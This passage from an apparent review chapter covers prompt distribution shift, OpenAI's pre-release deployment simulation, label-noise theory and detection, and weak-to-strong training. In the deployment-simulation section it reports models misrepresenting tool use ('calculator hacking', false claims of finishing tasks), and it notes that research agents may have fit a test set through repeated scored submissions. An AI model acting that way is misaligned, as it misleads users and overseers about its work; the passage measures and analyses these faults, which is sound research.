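Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this on a large scale. Their framework, called LENS, starts from 479,000 English prompts in WildChat, each the first message of a conversation, with the OpenAI model's reply as the training output. They divided the prompts in three ways:

- **Time:** twelve equal periods, which they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month answers prompts from a later month.
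- **User group:** eight groups, defined by how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. A model trained on one group answers another's prompts.
- **Region:** nine places, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. A model trained on one region answers prompts from another.

Seegmiller and Preum used 27 training sets and 192 combinations of training set and test set. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each training set, producing 81 models. The paper's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set again for every test set and base model it was paired with. The 27 sets contain at most 225,000 different prompts.

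For each combination, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts. In the region comparisons, for example, a model trained on Tokyo prompts and an oracle trained on California prompts would both answer 100 new prompts from California. GPT-4o then read each pair of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. The averages over the three base models were:

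| Type of shift | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The text of the paper also gives the user-group loss as 88%. The three outcomes in each row account for all but 2% to 3% of the comparisons.) Pairs of sets drawn at random from all the English prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so the prompts shifted considerably in all three cases. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, and heavy users often reused the same template.

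The "73% average loss" in the abstract is the share of comparisons that the oracle won, not a 73% fall in accuracy. GPT-4o recorded only which answer was better, so a model could lose 88% of comparisons by small margins and still give useful answers. With 16% ties, even two equally good models would each lose 42% of the time, so loss rates should not be compared with zero. The time-shifted models lost 44% of the time and won 37%, a real but modest disadvantage.

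### Why the losses don't follow the shift

Prompts differed less between user groups than between time periods, both by MAUVE and by the study's three other measures of shift, but the loss rate between groups was twice as high. Models trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on California prompts lost about 77% of comparisons, even though the MAUVE between the two sets of prompts was 0.54, the same as the average for time periods. Something other than the amount of shift must affect the results.

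Unequal amounts of training data can't be the reason, because the appendix describes samples of 10,000 prompts for every time and user-group model, including the oracles, and 5,000 for every region. The user-group and region oracles train only on prompts from the test group, but the time oracle trains on every month up to and including the test month. If the test month is 7 and the model it is compared with has seen months 0 to 3, about half of the oracle's prompts come from those four months and only an eighth from month 7. This overlap should make the two models' answers similar, so the time comparison probably understates how much old prompts hurt performance, and comparing its loss rate with the other two is misleading.

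The training replies are another possible cause, since several OpenAI models wrote them and the paper doesn't give the mix for each group. Seegmiller and Preum treat the differences as covariate shift, a change in the inputs only, but a group that mostly used GPT-4 would supply better training replies than one that mostly used GPT-3.5. Better replies can't explain most of the losses, though, because they tested every pair of groups in both directions. A model with better training replies would win as the oracle on its own group's prompts, and often as the outsider on another group's prompts too. Outsiders won only about 2% of the time, and this varied by only a point or two between settings.

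Who wrote the prompts may matter more. In the user-group and region comparisons, the oracle's training prompts and the test prompts came from the same pool of people. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but a heavy user's variations on a template would remain. Their examples suggest this happened. Both typical prompts from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. A Pennsylvania oracle may have learned what a few prolific users want. This probably isn't the full explanation either, because the losses varied little between user groups, some of which consist of people who sent few prompts.

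A control experiment would help settle the matter. Two models trained on separate random samples from the same group should win equally often, and if they didn't, the training or the judging would be faulty. Seegmiller and Preum measured prompt shift for 72 random pairs but report no win rates for them. They also don't say whether GPT-4o saw the two answers in random order. A fixed order alone wouldn't explain why the results for time are so much closer, unless the order differed between experiments. The paper reports 774 GPU-hours of computing at about two hours per training run, which would cover 387 runs, not 81, so it is unclear how the oracles were trained. The study's public repository, *pkseeg/lens* (2026), listed its code as still to come.

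LENS is good evidence that prompts change over time and differ between groups of users, and fair evidence that fine-tuning on old prompts makes a model somewhat worse. The 87% and 88% figures are too odd to use as estimates of how much a shift in prompts lowers performance.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

A company with its own traffic can test a new model on real prompts before releasing it. OpenAI's method for this, Deployment Simulation, has four steps:

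1. The team samples user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A grading model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. The share of replies with each fault becomes the forecast for the new model. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to see how good the forecast was.

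Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are also real but were selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation gave the correct direction in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

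That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts predicted no change. If small changes also count, the score is 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Most of the cases are also retrospective tests on earlier releases. The team committed to its forecasts before seeing the results only for GPT-5.4, and it did so after the model's release.

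Exact rates are harder to predict than directions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, but it had no advantage overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and Deployment Simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. But assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories with such large changes, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

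The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess.

Such an error could arise because users' prompts had changed since the team collected them, or because the replay differed from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes with two comparisons. First, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations and compared the results with what GPT-5.4 had done in the live product. The prompts matched, so any difference came from the simulated environment. Then they replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 and compared the results with the first replay, so that only the prompts differed.

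Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replays ran on different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce because the result of a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. For coding agents, the team used another language model to simulate the tools. At first, a model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model also had the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access.

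The finding that old prompts did little harm rests on GPT-5.2 conversations that were only 6 to 15 weeks older than the GPT-5.4 ones, and Williams and colleagues warn that a model with very different abilities could change what people ask. The method also replays only one reply, so it misses how users react to the new model, though early tests with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. It can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies on prompts chosen or written to provoke such behaviour.

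### What outsiders can use

Independent researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, most of them more than two years old. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public prompts can thus give a rough idea of how common a fault will be, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

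Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models. Given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predated the behaviour. But across all categories, 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of up to about 11 in either direction. The errors were largest in the six categories most related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, where the average error factor was about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges without tools, so it has few prompts that resemble the work people now give to agents.

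## Wrong labels: their effect and how they are found

Good input coverage helps little if the recorded outputs are wrong. The harm from wrong labels depends less on their number than on whether they are random or systematic.

### Random errors

Take two classes, and suppose that chance flips each label with the same probability $r$, whatever the input. A classifier whose true error rate is $e$ disagrees with the recorded label either when it is right and the label is flipped, or when it is wrong and the label is not. Its measured error rate is therefore

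$$e(1-r) + (1-e)r = r + (1-2r)\,e$$

As long as the fraction of flipped labels, $r$, is below one half, $1-2r$ is positive, so the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest measured error. With a fifth of the labels flipped, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 8% have measured rates of 23% and 24.8%. Both measured rates are far too high, but they still rank the classifiers correctly. When $r$ is one half, the labels carry no information, and when $r$ is higher, the ranking reverses.

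The cost of random errors is that learning takes more data. In the example they shrink the gap between the two classifiers from 3 points to 1.8, or 0.6 times its size. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes $1/0.6^2$ times as many. In general the factor is

$$\frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}$$

which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, about 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Angluin and Laird proved a guarantee with this factor in 1988.

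Random label errors do less harm when there are more classes, provided the errors are spread evenly across them. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, 40% of similar inputs still have the right label, and fewer than 7% have any particular wrong one.

### Errors that depend on the input

Now let the flip probability $r(x)$ vary from input to input. The measured error rate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y^*\}\big]$$

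where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every classifier. In the second, $1-2r(x)$ acts like an importance weight. A mistake counts 0.8 on inputs with 10% of labels flipped and 0.2 on inputs with 40% flipped. Where more than half of the labels are wrong the weight is negative, so training rewards the model for giving the wrong answer.

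The overall share of wrong labels can be a misleading measure of their effect. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a model can still learn the right rule, but it needs about 1.6 times as much data as it would with correct labels. If the wrong 10% are instead all the labels for one type of input, adding more data labeled the same way only makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that are completely random, such as annotators' slips, from errors that depend only on the true class and errors that also depend on the input, such as those on inputs that people find hard to classify. Researchers often simulate label errors by flipping labels at random because it is easy, but this can make models look more robust than they are. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*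 (2026) cites a 2022 study in which BERT coped well with artificial errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the input.

### Correcting the loss

If errors depend only on the true class, a team can correct for them with a noise transition matrix. Each entry gives the probability of a recorded label for a given true class. Suppose that annotators record 40% of memos as letters but never record a letter as a memo:

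| Recorded label | True letter | True memo |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Memo | 0 | 0.6 |

If a document is 80% likely to be a memo, the chance that its recorded label is "memo" is only $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so a model that predicts recorded labels will classify it as a letter. Such a model classifies a document as a memo only if the document is at least 83% likely to be one, even though most labels in both classes are correct.

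Loss correction, which Patrini and colleagues developed for deep networks in 2017, uses the matrix during training. The model outputs probabilities for the true classes. The training program multiplies them by the matrix to get probabilities for the recorded labels, and computes the loss on those. In the example, an output of 0.8 for "memo" becomes 0.48, which matches the share of such documents with that label, so changing the output would not lower the average loss. The team leaves out the multiplication once the model is in use.

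The matrix is hard to obtain. With 16 classes, it has 240 independent entries, which a team must estimate from a sample of checked labels or from the model's own predictions. If error rates vary within a class, for example because annotators misread only memos on headed paper, no single matrix describes them.

### Common patterns first, exceptions later

A large network can eventually fit any set of labels, including random errors, but it learns the common patterns first. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that human annotators labelled using ten classes. In the noisiest version, 39.4% of the labels they examined were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they disagreed with only 0.6%, because the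 network had memorised the errors.

This is probably because the correctly labelled cats all push the network's parameters in similar directions, while the random errors push in many directions and mostly cancel. The network then has to fit each error separately, which takes longer. Stopping training early can therefore keep many errors out of the model. Loss early in training also helps to find errors, because it is high for wrong labels. After two passes through the data, ranking the CIFAR-10N labels by loss separated wrong from right with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. After 40 passes, the AUC was 0.76.

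Both uses depend on wrong labels being exceptions to a pattern, so they can fail when the errors are systematic and form a pattern themselves. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found a clear case in a dataset of scanned documents. Some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 with other labels.

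### Confident learning

The best-known method for finding wrong labels is confident learning, from Northcutt and colleagues, which the software package cleanlab implements. It works as follows:

1. The team splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses it to compute class probabilities for the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
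2. Each class gets a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. An example counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, the most probable class wins.
4. The program counts how often each recorded label goes with each likely class. Examples where the two differ are the suspects.

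Here are eight invented documents:

| Document | Recorded label | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | Letter |
| 2 | Letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | Letter |
| 3 | Letter | 0.80 | 0.20 | Letter |
| 4 | Letter | 0.15 | 0.85 | Memo |
| 5 | Memo | 0.10 | 0.90 | Memo |
| 6 | Memo | 0.30 | 0.70 | Memo |
| 7 | Memo | 0.40 | 0.60 | None |
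| 8 | Memo | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |

The threshold for "letter" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.15, which is 0.70. For "memo" it is 0.65. Document 4 is labeled "letter", but its score for "memo" is well above the "memo" threshold, so the method flags it. The model also predicts a different label for document 8, but with too little confidence for the method to flag it.

The counts are three letters recorded as letters, one likely memo recorded as a letter, and two memos recorded as memos. The program scales up the counts so that each recorded label again accounts for four documents, which turns the two memos into four. It then estimates that one label in eight is wrong and that annotators record one memo in five as a letter. The second figure is an entry of the transition matrix. By default, cleanlab uses such estimates to decide how many examples to flag for each pair of classes, starting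 with those whose labels conflict most strongly with the model's predictions.

Class thresholds matter because models tend to be less confident about rare classes. In a toy dataset used by Chibane and colleagues, one class made up 90% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. A detector that ranked examples by raw confidence gave its lowest scores to examples of the rare class, whether or not their labels were wrong. Deleting those examples would have improved output fidelity but reduced input coverage. Calibrating the model first, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, largely fixed the problem, though it requires keeping some examples out of training.

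In their 2021 audit of ten widely used test sets, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, which people then checked. This audit produced the average error rate of at least 3.3% mentioned earlier. The figure is a minimum partly because people didn't check the labels that the method failed to flag. The audit also found that correcting the test labels can change how models rank.

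Confident learning has trouble with systematic errors because its models train on them too. Suppose document 4 is a memo on headed paper, and the annotators labeled every such memo as a letter. The other parts of the data contain the same error, so a model trained on them might give document 4 a 90% probability of being a letter. The method would then count the letter label as correct.

### An audit of 400,000 labels

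Larson and Leach tested this on RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents. It contains 400,000 pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, based on what each category contained. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page against these definitions, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about.

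They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the rest belonged in a different one. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the team moved to another category, 84% were memos.

If a tenth of the labels are wrong and a model's output matches 98.8% of all the labels, it must reproduce nearly nine-tenths of the wrong ones. Some of this could be memorisation, because 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. But a model cannot predict random errors on new pages, so many of the errors must follow patterns it has learned.

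On the 40,000 test pages, the review found 11.8% of labels wrong or unsure. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the same pages using eleven models trained on the original labels. The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. At its default settings, it found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and 40% to 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors, which is consistent with part of its accuracy coming from learning the errors.

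The method was still better than picking pages at random. Among the 4,719 pages it ranked as most suspicious, 35% to 40% had wrong or unsure labels, about three times the overall rate. The method is therefore a reasonable way to choose which labels to check first, but a low estimate from it is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

The human review is also imperfect. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between annotators was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the team describes the boundary between letters and memos as often unclear in its definitions. Another team's definitions would give a different error rate. But unclear categories don't explain confident learning's poor results, because it found only 11% to 26% of even the wrong labels for which the team could name the right category.

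Correcting the labels improved the trained models. Larson and Leach tested classifiers on about 1,000 documents from other sources. Training on the corrected dataset raised the accuracy of a simple classifier using features from SigLIP, a pretrained image model, from 87.7% to 95.6%. It raised the accuracy of a classifier that used only the text of each page from 84.6% to 85.7%.

A team that only needs to know the error rate can check a sample of the labels. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 9.8% of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 10.45% in the full review of the training set. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the work further by sending experts more labels from the groups where errors are hardest to predict, then reweighting the results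 to remove the bias. On 33,403 animal labels from a conservation project in Kenya, the method typically needed 603 expert reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee.

The Kenyan data also show that the consequences of wrong labels are hard to predict from the error rate. Payments to landowners can depend on a biodiversity score, which was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common animals may hardly change the score.

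### Finding errors a model has memorised

Confident learning requires training several new models. Li and colleagues published the label-swap audit in November 2026 for teams that have only a finished model and its training data. That model may have memorised the wrong labels, in which case its predictions agree with them.

The audit uses gradients instead. An example's gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to reduce the loss on that example. Memorising a label makes the gradient very small, but its pattern across the parameters largely survives. The audit has four steps:

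1. For each example, the program takes the sizes of the gradient's entries in the last few blocks of the network and divides them by their total. This leaves only the pattern.
2. It averages the patterns of all examples that carry the same label.
3. For each example, it finds the other class whose average pattern is most similar.
4. It recomputes the example's pattern with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class.

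A cat photograph labeled "dog" activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but the label produces the error signal for a dog. This combination of activations and error signal resembles neither class. Changing the label to "cat" makes the error signal match the activations.

On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, after the network had memorised 99% of the errors, the audit had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.757 for ranking examples by loss. Li and colleagues also compared it with confident learning:

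| Labels | Share wrong | AUC, confident learning | AUC, label-swap | Correct flags, confident learning | Correct flags, label-swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator per image | 5.2% | 0.981 | 0.900 | 83% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator per image | 16.5% | 0.991 | 0.972 | 94% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4% | 0.984 | 0.995 | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes confused | 39.9% | 0.691 | 0.935 | 56% | 95% |
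| Food-101N, labels from web searches | 19.2% | 0.891 | 0.876 | 46% | 74% |

Confident learning did better when people had made a modest number of labelling errors. Its estimates of the error rate were also closer, averaging 93% of the true rate across 11 sets of noisy labels, compared with 74% for the label-swap audit. The label-swap audit did better when random errors were very common or when the labels confused similar classes, and more of its flags were correct throughout. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes of training. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained, average accuracy was 90.2% with the label-swap audit and 90.3% with confident learning.

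A method can estimate the error rate accurately and still misidentify which labels are wrong. On Food-101N, confident learning estimated that 19.8% of labels were wrong, close to the true 19.2%, but more than half of the labels it flagged were correct. The estimate was close because the number of correct labels it flagged happened to be about the same as the number of wrong labels it missed.

The label-swap audit is much weaker on text. Its average AUC was 0.72 across nine combinations of language model and dataset, and once the models had memorised the errors, it usually estimated the error rate at 1% to 12% when the true rate was near 40%. It is also unclear how well the audit would work on RVL-CDIP. In the test with similar classes, 40% of each class's labels were wrong, so the average pattern for a label still came mostly from correct examples. But if annotators mislabel a whole type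 of document, those documents help to define the average pattern for the label they were wrongly given.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

A language model begins fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, which might protect it against wrong answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested this by corrupting the training outputs of three small models. For classifying reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was:

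| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered scores by at most 3.7 points, but flipping two-fifths lowered them by between 9 and 37. The theory for random errors predicts a similar pattern, since the data needed rises from 2.8 times to 25 times the amount needed with correct labels. The scores vary a good deal by chance, however, and Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none.

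In English-to-French translation, replacing 40% of the translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, only from 52.0 to 50.4. One explanation is that a flipped review label always gives the same wrong answer, while unrelated sentences share little that the model could learn. Typing and grammar errors in the inputs usually made little difference in any of the tasks.

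Wrong answers can even help if the reasoning that leads to them is partly sound. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to maths problems. Some solutions came from people and were correct. Others came from a larger model, and the team sorted these by whether the final answer was right. Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, then scored as follows:

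| Training solutions | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 17% | 29% |
| Larger model, right answer | 23% | 38% |
| Larger model, wrong answer | 19% | 40% |

Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the larger model's solutions resemble text the small model would produce, which makes them easier to learn from. Having the larger model rephrase the human solutions, without changing their content, raised the MATH score from 17% to 20%. Second, solutions with a wrong final answer often consist of mostly good steps. Of ten wrong-answer solutions the team read, six had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed.

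Correctness still matters. In Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of arithmetic operations, the same model scored 36% after training on right answers and 16% after training on wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues also mixed in solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The MATH score fell from 23% with none of these solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half and 8% when they made up all of it. Before training, the model scored 12%. They report the best test score from each training run, which inflates every method's score, and the GSM8K training sets had only 594 examples, so the two-point lead for wrong answers there is weak evidence.

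Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned a much larger model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data, which lowers performance dramatically according to the abstract but insignificantly according to the results section. The experiment can't settle the question, because its "100% correct" comparison is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, rather than GPT-4o fine-tuned on entirely correct answers. The loss caused by the errors therefore can't be separated from any caused by fine-tuning itself.

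### Students that surpass their teachers

If a model can ignore some of the errors in its training labels, it may end up more accurate than whoever supplied them. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels the data for a stronger one. Researchers study it partly as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They usually measure success by the performance gap recovered:

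$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 70% when trained on the teacher's labels but would score 80% when trained on true labels, the PGR is 0.5.

OpenAI researchers introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). When they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

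A simple case shows how a student can beat its teacher. Suppose that the student learns by minimising squared error, and that it can represent the true function and any weighted sum of a fixed set of features. The teacher's error splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't. With unlimited labelled data, the student learns the truth plus $e_{\text{in}}$, so

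$$\text{teacher's error} - \text{student's error} = \big(\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2\big) - \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

This is also the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels it trained on. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) likewise reports that the gain roughly equals the misfit between the two models.

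The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best one. Suppose one teacher has a squared error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, and another has a squared error of 3, all of which the student can represent. The first teacher is less accurate but produces the better student. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that even knowing exactly how several teachers' errors relate to one another may not be enough to determine which mixture of their labels is best for a given student. Unlabelled data isn't always enough to identify the best mixture either, but a limited number of correct labels is.

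A large network can represent almost any error, so something else has to stop it from copying the teacher's mistakes. One option is to end training before the student learns too many of them, as in the networks that *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses. Regularisation can also help, depending on the teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies how fast error falls as data grows, and finds that a student can always improve on this rate if the teacher is poorly tuned and its errors come mainly from chance variation in its training data. If the teacher is optimally tuned, the student can't improve the rate.

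Another approach is to filter the teacher's labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's answers was right, and kept only the answers that the network scored highest. On multiple-choice questions, students trained on these answers did about as well as students trained on true labels. The difference was not significant in five of eight settings, and the filtered labels were significantly better in one. The method needs correct labels for a related set of questions, and it worked less well when the task format changed.

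The measured improvement depends on the starting point. In one setting, the teacher scored 52.6% and the 14-billion-parameter student already scored 79.4% before training. Training raised the student's score to 86.0% with randomly chosen teacher labels, 87.1% with filtered teacher labels and 87.0% with true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score, which gives 87% recovery for the random labels and 101% for the filtered ones. By the PGR formula, which starts from the teacher's score, the student would have recovered 78% of the gap without any training.

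The highest PGR on a preference task comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The task was to predict which chat response people prefer, the kind of problem on which GPT-4 had done poorly in 2023. Two of the human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Part of that result may come from fitting the test set, because the agents could submit unlimited test predictions and see each score. Their best method also worked on separate maths and coding data.

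Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, extends the noise transition matrix by letting the teacher's error rates vary with the example. It combines these estimates with the strong model's judgement to infer the probable true label. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that better prompting could have drawn out stronger preferences, since they had only asked the model for a one-token choice between two responses.

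## Labels that record something other than what was wanted

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to learn from. Suppose a hospital wants a model to find the patients who need the most care, but trains it on what each patient's care cost. The recorded output $y$ is then cost, while the intended output $y^*$ is need. Checking the labels for errors would not reveal this mismatch, since the billing figures may all be correct.

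### Predicting cost instead of need

A proxy is a label that stands in for something harder to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Many American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

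Obermeyer and colleagues had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, covering 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of this score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

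The algorithm treated Black and white patients similarly when judged by its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the team also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that Black patients were sicker by those measures too.

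The two findings are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including poor transport, competing demands from work, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. If each condition costs $2,000 a year in one group and $1,600 in another, a patient with four conditions in the first group and a patient with five in the second both cost $8,000. A perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score, so predicting cost more accurately would not close this gap in illness.

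Changing the label narrowed it. The team trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the top 3% of patients by each model's score:

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
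| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not from relabelling. The simulation replaces healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold are equally healthy.

Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

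The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When the label combined health and cost, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and no record shows how a patient would have fared without it. Developers assume that the sickest patients benefit most. A team can rarely avoid proxies, but it can compare its model's scores with a second measure of the same goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health records.

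### The question put to annotators

When people supply the labels, the wording of the question can have a similar effect. A school that wants to detect dress code breaches might ask annotators whether each photograph shows high skin exposure, and count every "yes" as a breach. It could also show them the rule and ask whether the outfit breaks it. If the rule forbids high skin exposure, the two questions seem equivalent.

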